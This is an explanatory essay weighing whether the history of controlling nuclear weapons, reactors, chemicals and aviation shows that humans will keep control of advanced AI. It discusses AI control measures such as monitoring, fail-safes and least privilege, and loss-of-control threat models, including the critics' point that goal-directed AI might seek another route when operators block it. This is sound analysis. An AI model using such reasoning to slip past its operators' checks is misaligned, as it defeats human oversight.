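# Human control over past technologies as a guide to advanced AI

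## What is the argument from past technologies?

The argument from past technologies is a reason some writers give for expecting people to keep control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning AI systems that match or beat people at most intellectual work and can carry out long tasks on their own. It starts from history. People run nuclear reactors, ship chlorine by rail, fly in airliners and leave their bank balances to computers. Each of these frightened somebody once, and on the whole each does what its operators want. In steps, the argument goes:

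1. Powerful technologies of the past raised fears of disaster.
2. Those technologies stayed under human direction anyway: they did what their operators intended, and the operators could stop or correct them.
3. Advanced AI is a powerful technology.
4. So advanced AI will probably stay under human direction.
5. So advanced AI will probably turn out well.

Hardly anyone writes it out this baldly, and most published versions skip a step or attach a condition.

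Step 1 matters because it affects how much weight to give current worries about AI. Many informed people worry about AI, and ordinarily that would be evidence of danger. If informed people worried just as much about earlier technologies and nothing came of it, their worry about AI is weaker evidence. But the record of such fears may cover only about 160 years. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds no dread of technological catastrophe in the early Industrial Revolution, from the 1770s on. Benjamin Franklin, watching prototype hot-air balloons, saw that air power would change war and hoped it would teach rulers the folly of fighting. The article dates the change in mood to the Second Industrial Revolution, which began around the 1860s. Some of the fears since then may have been justified. Where people feared boiler explosions and passed boiler laws, the improved safety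 that followed doesn't show that they were wrong to be afraid.

### Forecasting from similar cases

The move from steps 2 and 3 to step 4 is a forecast that takes what forecasters call the outside view. They set aside the details of the case and ask how often similar cases, known as the reference class, ended one way or the other. The frequency of each outcome gives them a default prior, the probability they start from before weighing evidence specific to the case.

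Car insurance is an everyday example. When a 22-year-old asks for a quote, the insurer has never seen her drive, and her assurance that she is careful is weak evidence because most drivers would say the same. So the insurer looks up other 22-year-olds. If 8 in 100 of them made a claim last year, the default prior is 8%, and the insurer needs no theory of why young drivers crash to set it. The insurer then raises the estimate if there is evidence about her in particular, such as two speeding tickets.

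But the same woman also belongs to the classes of country dwellers and of nurses who drive home after night shifts, and these classes have different claim rates. An insurer with millions of records can test which grouping predicts best. Nobody can run that test for advanced AI. The record looks reassuring if we class AI with major inventions, since none of them has wiped out humanity, but grim if we class it with arrivals of a cleverer species, since *Homo sapiens* is the only human species left. Step 3 therefore assumes more than it seems to. Almost everyone agrees that AI is a powerful technology, but the argument also needs "powerful technologies" to be the right class for judging its risk.

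The outside view has a decent reputation, and an early debate about Covid shows both why people trust it and how it can fail. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the optimists from AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect very fast AI progress, recalls how the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps on 3 March 2020. "Growthers" extrapolated from the coronavirus's rapid spread in Wuhan to a pandemic. "Base-raters" accepted the growth curves but thought the very bad scenarios unlikely, because most of the world changes slowly most of the time. In their favour, Cowen cited Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting and had found this approach often more reliable than expert opinion. The growthers were proved right within days. One case can't settle which approach is better, and the forecasters acknowledge that other scares, perhaps including the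 one over Halley's Comet in 1910, proved unfounded. But the base-raters were wrong to keep relying on the default prior after strong evidence about this virus had arrived.

### Four meanings of "control"

When people say that a technology is under control, they may mean any of four things:

- It does what its operators intend.
- It stays where they put it.
- They can stop it.
- Its effects are good.

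A technology can be under control in one of these senses but not in another. A solid-fuel rocket booster does what its engineers intend, but they cannot turn it off once it is burning. A stubble fire can spread beyond the field where the farmer lit it, though the fire brigade may still put it out. Cigarettes have killed a great many people, even though they burn as their makers designed them to, stay between the smoker's fingers and go out when the smoker stubs them out.

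In step 2, a technology is under human direction when it does what its operators intend and they can stop or correct it. Such a technology is usually contained too, because operators mostly intend it to stay where it is. Loss of control means that both conditions fail, so the system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. For example, a lift that opens at the wrong floor is not doing what anyone intended, but nobody has lost control of it, because an engineer can switch it off.

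Step 5 concludes from premises about intention, containment and stopping that the outcome will be benign, meaning that a technology's effects will be good or tolerable overall. The earlier steps don't support this conclusion, because people can control a technology without its effects being good. The argument needs a further premise, such as that people who direct a technology mostly direct it to good ends, and notice and repair the harm when they don't. Cigarettes are a problem for that premise. So is misuse, which is harm done by a technology that is working as its user intends, as when a burglar breaks in with a crowbar. Good effects don't require control either. The mould that led Alexander Fleming to penicillin contaminated his culture plate by accident.

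A defender could instead support step 5 directly by claiming that most technologies have done more good than harm. That may well be true, but it is a second track record with its own counting problems, and it doesn't depend on whether humans directed those technologies.

### The fullest version: AI as a normal technology

The most developed modern form of the argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". They use the phrase to describe present AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to prescribe how to treat it. They see AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and they argue that keeping control requires neither drastic policy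 nor technical breakthroughs.

Much of the essay is about how fast AI will spread. Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. They compare AI to electricity. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos barely showed in the productivity figures, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor saw a similar pattern in the early figures for AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but their use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If adoption takes decades, regulators and firms have time to deal with failures while they are still small.

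The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, even when institutions are cautious. Hospitals were slow to install approved prediction software, yet one study found 76% of doctors already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking the hospital. The AI companies adopt their own models faster still. Slow adoption is also a better argument about the economy than about control. In a May 2026 recap, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves rely on slow adoption in their case about jobs, but they base their case about misuse on the balance between attackers and defenders, since an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt anything.

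For safety, Narayanan and Kapoor draw more on the history of regulation. Garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat lines, mines and early airlines all once competed by skimping on safety, because other people bore the consequences. Regulation made the firms bear them, and they stopped competing this way. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same thing happening with self-driving cars, where the careful company, Waymo, pulled ahead while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Those are only a few companies in one industry, so they are weak evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor also give social media as a counterexample. Nobody could easily trace a harm to a product, market pressure did not align profit with the public good, and regulators were slow. They expect some uses of AI to turn out like transport and others like social media, which is a fair reading of the record but less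 comforting than step 4.

The part of the essay that bears most directly on human direction concerns what engineers should try to prevent. Loss of control, as the two authors picture it, needs two things to happen: growing capability gives AI systems more power, and the powerful systems then act against people's interests. Many researchers who fear that outcome doubt that anyone can prevent the growth in power, so they work on alignment, which means getting a system to aim at what its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining dangerous power at all. Their methods come largely from ordinary engineering:

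- audits before release, and monitoring afterwards;
- fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state;
- circuit breakers, which halt it when it crosses a set threshold;
- "least privilege", the security rule that gives each user or program only the access its task requires;
- designs that let people undo what the system has done.

People who make this argument cite nuclear reactors as one example. Automatic devices handle the processes that are too fast for people, while people stay in charge of the reactor as a whole.

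A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, goes further and says that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". It openly assumes that AI systems will not become meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. The AI Futures Project agrees that control methods are valuable in the early stages, and that they might work indefinitely on systems that stay weak and "unagentic", meaning that they do little on their own initiative. But it doubts that AI will stay like that, so the two sides disagree less about the methods than about how capable and agentic the systems under control will be.

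Narayanan and Kapoor give no probabilities for these claims. They describe the essay as the statement of a worldview, offer what they take to be the median outcome, and say they do not know what comes after the world they describe. In the guide, they say their thesis that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies is a very weak claim. They add that if they are wrong, they will more likely be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

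They also reject forecasts based on historical frequencies. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they write that a grounded probability needs either a reference class, as with car accidents and insurance, or a precise model, as in poker, and that AI risk has neither. So the best-known defence of the argument from past technologies is, strictly speaking, not an outside-view argument. It relies on mechanisms seen in history (slow adoption, regulation, fail-safes) rather than a success rate. A critic therefore can't defeat it by proposing a reference class with worse outcomes, and a reader can't derive a default prior from it.

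It also covers less than steps 1 to 5. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, and when discussing accidents they compare AI with nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. They also stop short of step 5. They expect AI to cause the kinds of damage earlier technologies caused, such as inequality, and think that getting the benefits will take hard work and painful choices.

### Cruder versions

Other writers argue from the track record itself. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson sympathetically summarises the historical case, saying that new technologies normally inflate bubbles, destroy some jobs and create others, go through a period of safety chaos, and set off a contest between attack and defence that settles down "without destroying the world". As evidence that AI fits the pattern, Thompson cites average economic growth and unemployment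 below 5% three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. However, a system could escape its operators' control without affecting growth or unemployment. Thompson then asks what happens if the essay is wrong, and notes that although cars changed a great deal, they never turned themselves into fighter jets.

The political commentator Richard Hanania makes a blunter version of the argument in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*. He finds it hard to think of many voluntarily adopted technologies that did not leave the world better off in the long run, and infers that AI will be a massive boon if it does not destroy humanity. This track record supports only his claim about good effects. He does not discuss whether people directed those technologies, and he treats the danger of extinction separately. He lists eight reasons why the pessimists might be wrong, gives each a probability that he admits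 to making up, and multiplies to get a 12% chance that AI is an existential risk and a 4% chance that it is one people could do something about. The multiplication works only if the eight reasons are independent, and he concedes that some overlap. Hanania still thinks 4% is high enough that people should work on the problem, but he opposes frightening politicians into delay, citing nuclear power as the precedent.

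A third version of the argument is based on past fears rather than past technologies. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, presents AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, including the "age of famine" that a magazine announced in 1964, the claim in the early 1970s that the earth could not sustain 4 billion people, and peak oil. Most of these were forecasts about food, fuel and population. They are some evidence of how often predictions of doom come true, but very little evidence of whether people can control a machine. One item fits poorly in a list of failed predictions. A pundit warned in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time, and a pandemic began within months and killed 7 million people in three years, by the essay's own count.

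Similar arguments were common well before the 2025 essay. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) catalogue and criticise sceptical arguments, including that people will adapt to AI as they adapted to earlier changes, that no catastrophe on this scale has happened yet, and that nobody wrote rules for aeroplanes before working out how to fly. They think the confidence in adaptation is misplaced because they expect AI to advance too fast and too unpredictably for safety work to keep pace without a deliberate effort.

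The critics' main objection, more than speed, is that earlier technologies had no goals. A reactor or an airliner does not choose actions for their expected results, or try another route when an operator blocks the first. If advanced AI systems do both, a long record of controlling technologies that never worked against their operators is weak evidence about whether people can control these systems.

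## Did nuclear technology stay under human direction?

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for step 2 of the argument, the claim that powerful technologies stayed under human direction. As far as anyone has disclosed, no nuclear weapon has exploded by accident or without authorization. But governments have released many documents about occasions when one might have, and on some of those occasions very little prevented an explosion.

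### Keeping a bomb from exploding

A military wants a bomb that always works when a commander orders it and never works otherwise. These demands conflict, because any switch that can prevent an accident can also fail in wartime and turn the weapon into a dud. The US Army objected for this reason in the late 1950s when engineers at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, wanted to add an extra switch to missile warheads. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, by the Sandia engineer Weaver, covers the history of such safeguards.

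For the first decade, the main safeguard was to keep the nuclear core apart from the bomb until shortly before use, so a crash could set off the conventional explosives but not a nuclear detonation. In the late 1950s designers moved to "sealed-pit" weapons, which have the nuclear material inside from the start. These were ready sooner, but safety now depended on keeping stray electricity away from the detonators. Sandia therefore introduced the environmental sensing device, which closes a circuit only when it registers conditions such as the acceleration of a launch or the air pressure at a set altitude. Sandia staff called these devices "goofproofers", and Air Force officers told them bluntly that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to a history by a former Sandia official that the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, got declassified. The devices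 gave weaker protection if a bomb fell out of an aircraft by accident, because it would go through much the same conditions as one dropped on purpose.

Other safeguards restricted what people could do with the weapons. Under a two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon. The general in charge of American bombers was already citing a "Two-Man Policy" in 1959, and a Sandia report of October 1961 recommended the rule along with coded locks, later known as permissive action links. These locks keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code, which a higher headquarters can withhold. In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), President Kennedy ordered locks for all American weapons stationed with NATO commands. An attached memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things a lock might do, in order of difficulty: stop a lone "psychotic",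 satisfy the law on American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops during a crisis, and make a stolen weapon useless. Wiesner thought the existing hardware would probably manage the first and would deter the third. The fourth required a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

In 1968 the Pentagon set numerical limits. The chance of an accidental nuclear detonation was to be at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and at most one in a million in any given accident. Sandia's new safety group then found that it could not tell whether existing weapons met the limits. There had been too few accidents to calculate from, and when the engineers burned and crushed components, parts that were supposed to block electricity let it through. So they redesigned the system around three kinds of part:

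- Barriers seal the detonators off from stray energy.
- A "strong link" is a switch in the barrier that passes current only after it receives a complicated signal that is very unlikely to arise by chance. If it receives a wrong signal, it locks.
- A "weak link" is a component the bomb can't work without, made to fail at a lower temperature than the barriers, so that a fire disables the bomb before it can open a path to the detonators.

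If two such sets of safeguards each fail in one accident in a thousand, and they fail independently, both will fail in one accident in a million. Weaver concedes that independence gets harder to guarantee as a design gets more complex. The military was also slow to adopt the new system. In 1990, more than twenty years after engineers recommended it, half of the American stockpile still lacked it.

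### Four close calls

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out, each with a yield of about four megatons. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reconstructs what happened to each. The breakup pulled out the first bomb's safety pins, a step that normally needs a human decision, and this started the bomb's generator. The parachute opened, more of the arming devices operated in their proper order, and the bomb landed almost intact. It did not explode because the arming switch was still set to "safe". The second bomb's parachute did not open, so a timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact with the ground turned that bomb's switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts inside.

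Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, concluded that three of the first bomb's four safety mechanisms had failed, leaving one "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". That switch worked, but shorted wires or human error had accidentally turned on switches of the same sort on other flights. Nobody could have intervened once the bombs were falling.

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union sent four submarines towards Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October 1962, American ships and aircraft forced one of them, B-59, to the surface. Witnesses disagree about what happened on board. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) includes an account by Vadim Orlov, the submarine's head of radio intercepts. According to Orlov, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted "We're going to blast them now!" while the submarine was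 still submerged, but then consulted two officers, including the brigade's chief of staff, Vasily Arkhipov, and decided to surface.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, placed the dangerous moment after Savitsky's submarine had surfaced. In his account, which the National Security Archive (2022) draws from an interview, Savitsky climbed the conning tower into searchlights and cannon fire from low-flying aircraft, believed that war had begun, and ordered the crew to dive and prepare the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still up on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the torpedo officer. Nobody knows how close Savitsky came to firing, because Ketov was not there, Orlov did not see the exchange on the tower, and Arkhipov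 avoided the question of the torpedo in his only public talk about that night. In both versions, Arkhipov stopped Savitsky, perhaps with some help from the officer on the stairway, and no lock or sensor did.

NORAD is the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow got into its live warning display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president aboard. But the command centres also received data straight from the satellites and radars, and within a minute officers noticed that these showed no launches. They ruled the warning false in under six minutes, according to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter in *NORAD False Alarm*, by Odom, Brzezinski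 and Brown (1979). Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated. Brown's report was written at the time and is much more detailed, though he had a reason to sound reassuring.

A 46-cent chip caused the failures of June 1980. NORAD's computer sent a constant stream of messages to the other command centres, partly to check that the lines were working, and each normally reported "000" missiles. The chip began inserting 2s. At 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed 2 missiles and then 200. Two minutes later the duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD reported at 2.28 that no sensor had detected anything, and the crews soon shut the engines down. But false numbers kept appearing on other screens. At 2.49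 a Pentagon officer raised the alert to a conference one level below the one that includes the president, even though NORAD had judged the data false nine minutes earlier. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The incident lasted 33 minutes.

Three days later, the false missile warnings returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. Bomber crews started their engines again, although everyone now knew the system was producing errors. The independent sensors worked every time, and people did override the computer, but they were slow to do it because they were following checklists written for a real attack.

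In the best-known story of the period, told by the former defence secretary Robert Gates, one of these alarms led an aide to wake the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles. The aide then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when a third call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980. The aide, William Odom, had been through a similar false alarm in October 1979, when a radar in Oregon misidentified a space object as a missile. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, he told Brzezinski that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

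Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from a new satellite system. The system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. The most likely explanation, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), is that the satellite, a missile field in Montana and the sun had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. According to *Nuclear false alarm* in Physics Today, he also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. He believed that investigators later tried to blame him for the episode.

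Popular accounts probably overstate Petrov's role when they say he prevented a nuclear war. Three more layers of command were above his, and Soviet plans were to retaliate once warheads had exploded on Soviet soil, not to launch on a satellite's warning. If everyone had believed the alarm, it might have led to a preliminary order to get the missiles ready. Still, Forden and colleagues call the launch arrangements of that night unclear, and Petrov could not know what the generals would do if he confirmed the attack.

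### The official count

The United States officially counts 32 accidents involving its nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. The Pentagon's list, reprinted with comments in the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), covers the loss or theft of a weapon, fire, an explosion of any kind, radioactive contamination, public hazard, and any unauthorised launch that could risk war. Only two, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in Greenland in 1968, spread nuclear material widely. The compilers say the list is complete to the best of their knowledge but acknowledge that the armed services' early reporting rules varied.

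The total rose from 17 in 1968 to 27 in 1977, as Maggelet and Oskins (2014) note in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, and the current 32 leaves out four accidents with Thor missiles at Johnston Island in 1962, at least two of which the Pentagon had announced at the time. A report that Sandia commissioned in 1970 found that at least 1,200 weapons had been involved in "significant" incidents and accidents by March 1968, the journalist Eric Schlosser told Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013). The two numbers are compatible because one counts serious accidents and the other counts weapons, including those in lesser mishaps. Neither covers the false warnings at NORAD or Soviet, British, French, Chinese, Indian or Pakistani weapons.

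### Reactors

Operators of nuclear power stations have lost control of reactors in three major accidents. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control panel light suggested that the valve had shut, but it showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to shut. The operators thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. More than two hours passed before someone closed a backup valve, and about half the core melted. The containment building held nearly all the radioactivity, and researchers have found no deaths they can clearly attribute to the release.

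Chernobyl best fits the definition of loss of control. On 26 April 1986, the crew were running a test at low power with some safety systems switched off. In this type of reactor, the nuclear reaction could speed up as the cooling water turned to steam. When the crew pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods' graphite tips entered first and briefly raised the power further. The reactor, which had no full containment building, exploded. About 30 workers and firefighters died within a few months.

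The eventual number of cancer deaths from Chernobyl is much less certain. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, projected up to 4,000 deaths among the roughly 600,000 people with the highest exposure. Researchers led by Elisabeth Cardis estimated about 16,000 across Europe by 2065, with a range from 6,700 to 38,000, and Greenpeace put the figure at 93,000. The estimates differ partly because they cover different populations and partly because nobody can directly measure the effect of very small doses. Most forecasters assume that risk is proportional to dose, however small, so a tiny dose to each of hundreds of millions of people still adds up to thousands of predicted deaths.

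When the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, the reactors at Fukushima shut down properly. But a shut-down core still gives off heat, and the tsunami that followed flooded the generators that powered the cooling pumps. Three cores melted over the next few days. The plant's operator had calculated in 2008 that a wave of that height was possible, but had not built defences against it. Japan's government has accepted one worker's death from lung cancer as caused by radiation, while one early model projected between 15 and 1,100 cancer deaths worldwide. The evacuation has done more harm so far. Local authorities attribute over 2,000 deaths, mostly among old people, to the stress and disrupted care that followed the disaster.

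The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). There were three accidents in that time, or one per 6,700 reactor-years. If we count melted cores instead, there were five, or one per 4,000. With just over 400 reactors running, the first rate would mean an accident roughly every 16 years. But three accidents are very few to calculate a rate from. Even if the underlying risk had been constant, which it surely wasn't, they would be compatible with anything from about one accident per 2,300 reactor-years to one per 32,000. American regulators use one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark, and we can't tell from the record whether the world's reactors meet it.

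### Are such accidents normal?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow attributed the Three Mile Island accident to two properties of the system, complexity and tight coupling. A system is complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that the operators neither expect nor see, and tightly coupled if one failure leads to the next too fast for anyone to step in. Perrow argued that in a system with both, small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one, however careful the staff are. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds parts that can interact. In the 1980 alarms, for example, the false reports of missiles arrived in messages that NORAD sent constantly, partly to check its circuits.

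A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin started from the opposite observation, that some organisations run dangerous, complicated systems for years with hardly any serious accidents. The group studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found that these "high-reliability organisations", as it called them, share certain habits. Their leaders put safety first, they have backups for people as well as equipment, they train constantly, they learn from small errors, and they let whoever is closest to a problem act on it. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop the landings.

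The political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory against the Berkeley group's in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the archives of the American nuclear forces. He chose these forces as a hard case for Perrow because they had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, and had never had an accidental detonation. If the Berkeley group was right, there should have been few serious close calls, and the forces should have learned well from each. Sagan found many serious close calls, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis. One night in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so the pilots heard the signal to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear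 weapons. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

Sagan concluded that the archives supported Perrow more than the Berkeley group. He was especially critical of how the organisations learned. After the false warnings, officials blamed a chip or a misplaced tape instead of the design of the warning system. In a covering note on the November 1979 alarm, Brzezinski told Carter that Brown considered the system "vindicated" because people had contained and corrected the errors. Sandia's files show a similar pattern. In 1974 its engineers told the Pentagon that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed refitting or retirement, and the response was mostly delay. Senior officials reasoned that since no weapon had gone off by accident, there was time for more studies.

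Some evidence does suggest that safety improved. After the false alarm of November 1979, NORAD learned enough not to send up fighters during another in June 1980, and the most recent accident on the official American list dates from 1980. But much of the improvement came from giving up a dangerous practice, which is closer to Perrow's remedy than to the Berkeley group's. The Air Force stopped flying bombers on constant alert in 1968, the day after the Thule crash. Perrow's theory is also weak in one respect, because it predicts an eventual catastrophe but not when, so eighty years without one can't refute it. Sagan's files do show that the nuclear forces were less reliable than they claimed. How much reassurance the survivors of so many near misses can take from them is a separate, partly statistical question.

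### Who kept control, and for what

Nuclear technology has stayed under human direction, except in the reactor accidents and, in part, in at least one weapons test. In the American Bravo test of March 1954, the bomb went off when and where its designers intended, but it yielded 15 megatons instead of the about 6 they expected, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would react. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

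Engineering and independent sensors deserve much of the credit for the rest. But on B-59 the outcome depended on one officer's judgement, and in his bunker Petrov alone had to decide what to report. Both men were exercising human direction, so their cases count in favour of step 2, but they are a poor basis for a forecast. A different chief of staff might have panicked as well, and a different duty officer might have trusted the satellites.

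The worst harm nuclear weapons have done happened while they were under human control. On 6 and 9 August 1945, American crews dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki on their government's orders. Estimates of deaths by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to 210,000, more than all but the most extreme estimates for Chernobyl. People still argue about whether the bombings shortened the war and saved other lives, but nobody disputes that the government intended them, that the crews could have turned back until they released the bombs, and that both bombs worked.

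## How far did chemicals and aviation come under control?

Aviation is the strongest case for step 2 of the argument, because people got several hundred times better at preventing airliner crashes. Airliners have crashed often enough for statisticians to measure that improvement, whereas three reactor accidents are too few to show a trend. The record for chemicals is more mixed, because much of the harm came from products that worked as their makers intended.

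### How much safer flying became

Commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, at the start of the jet age, and fewer than five by 1969, according to Boeing data cited in a history by the Flight Safety Foundation, a safety charity. The accidents and departures listed in Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) give a rate of about 0.09 for 2025. The 1959 rate is unreliable because jets made so few flights that year, but nobody disputes the size of the fall since the 1960s.

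Boeing's figures for 2025 leave out the year's worst crash, Air India Flight 171, which killed 260 people in June. Investigators had not settled the cause when Boeing published its figures. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, includes the crash and counts four fatal accidents on scheduled flights in 2025, or 0.11 per million departures, down from 0.27 the year before. Deaths still rose from 296 to 387. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, also covers charter flights and counts eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights. One or two crashes can change a single year's rate a lot, so IATA's five-year averages are a better guide. They fell from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

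Passengers may care more about their own chance of dying. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated this risk at 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, in a paper summarised in MIT News's *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. Their figures include deliberate attacks, which the manufacturers' statistics mostly leave out. But the risk per boarding in the countries with the worst records was still about 36 times that in the countries with the best.

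### Three Comets

The Comet, made by the British firm de Havilland, was the first jet airliner and entered service on 2 May 1952. Exactly a year later, one broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta with 43 people on board. An Indian inquiry blamed the storm, or the way the pilot flew through it. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes what followed in *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. On 10 January 1954 a second Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing 35. The airline grounded its Comets while de Havilland modified every part it thought might have failed, including the wings, controls and engines, but nobody suspected that the cabin was wearing out. Flights resumed on 23 March, and on 8 April a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. This time the authorities withdrew the aircraft's certificate.

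Investigators then put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water. They repeatedly pumped extra water into the cabin and let it out to imitate the pressure changes of flight. Water hardly compresses, so the cabin could split without exploding. The fuselage had already made 1,230 real flights. After 1,830 simulated ones, it tore open at the corner of a squarish window, where stress had concentrated and repeated loads had cracked the metal, a process called fatigue. The investigators worked out where the matching wreckage from Elba should have fallen. Within hours of moving the search there, the recovery team found a piece of cabin roof with the marks of fatigue.

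De Havilland had tested for fatigue, and its test fuselage had lasted 16,000 pressure cycles. But the company had earlier pumped the same fuselage up to twice its normal pressure, which accidentally toughened the metal at the window corners. The Comets in service had not had this treatment and were lasting only about 1,000 flights. In 1956, British rules began to require fatigue tests on a cabin that had not undergone earlier strength tests. Later Comets had oval windows, and Boeing designed its 707 so that if one part cracked, others would carry the load.

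The aviation industry did learn, but 21 people died on the third Comet to crash because Comets returned to service before anyone knew why the second had crashed.

### Why airlines learned so well

An international treaty, the Chicago Convention, now obliges governments to investigate air accidents. Under its rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents rather than to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, and it can criticise the FAA because the two are separate.

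Airlines must also report serious incidents in which nobody was hurt. A crash near Washington in December 1974 showed the danger of keeping such incidents private. A TWA crew misunderstood an ambiguous approach clearance and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way of warning TWA's. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential system through which anyone in American aviation can report a mistake.

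IATA found that governments properly completed only 63% of the air accident reports required of them for 2019 to 2023. African governments completed 19%, and African airlines have the highest accident rate. But a higher completion rate doesn't always go with a lower accident rate. Russia and its neighbours completed the highest share of reports (81%) and still have more accidents per flight than the world average. A well-written report won't help an airline that ignores it, and countries can learn from each other's crashes.

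Better aircraft account for much of the rest. Airbus sorts jets into four generations in *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026). The first had 2.45 fatal accidents per million flights, the second 1.11, the third 0.14 and the fourth 0.04. The third generation added screens that show pilots their position and alarms that warn of high ground. In the fourth, computers stop pilots from flying the aircraft outside safe limits. Airbus sells most of the fourth-generation jets, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. Its figures for the first two generations also date from decades when training and air traffic control were worse. Comparing the third and fourth is fairer because both rates cover the past ten years.

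A regulator has to certify a new type of aircraft before it may carry passengers. The FAA wants each system that could cause a crash to average a billion flight hours between failures. Nobody can test this directly, because a single system would have to run for more than 114,000 years. Engineers therefore fit a second part that can do the job if the first fails, and estimate the chance that both fail by multiplying their individual chances of failure, as Sandia did for nuclear bombs.

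In *The Aviation Paradox*, the sociologist John Downer (2017) argues that jets are safe because of experience, and that these calculations can't be what makes them safe. Tests never quite match real flying, and backups can fail for a shared reason, as when a flock of birds hits both engines. Manufacturers gain experience by building thousands of nearly identical aircraft, studying every failure and changing the design very slowly. Electronic flight controls, for example, were used in military aircraft for decades before airliners had them. When a regulator predicts that a new jet will be reliable, it is mostly relying on the record of the previous one.

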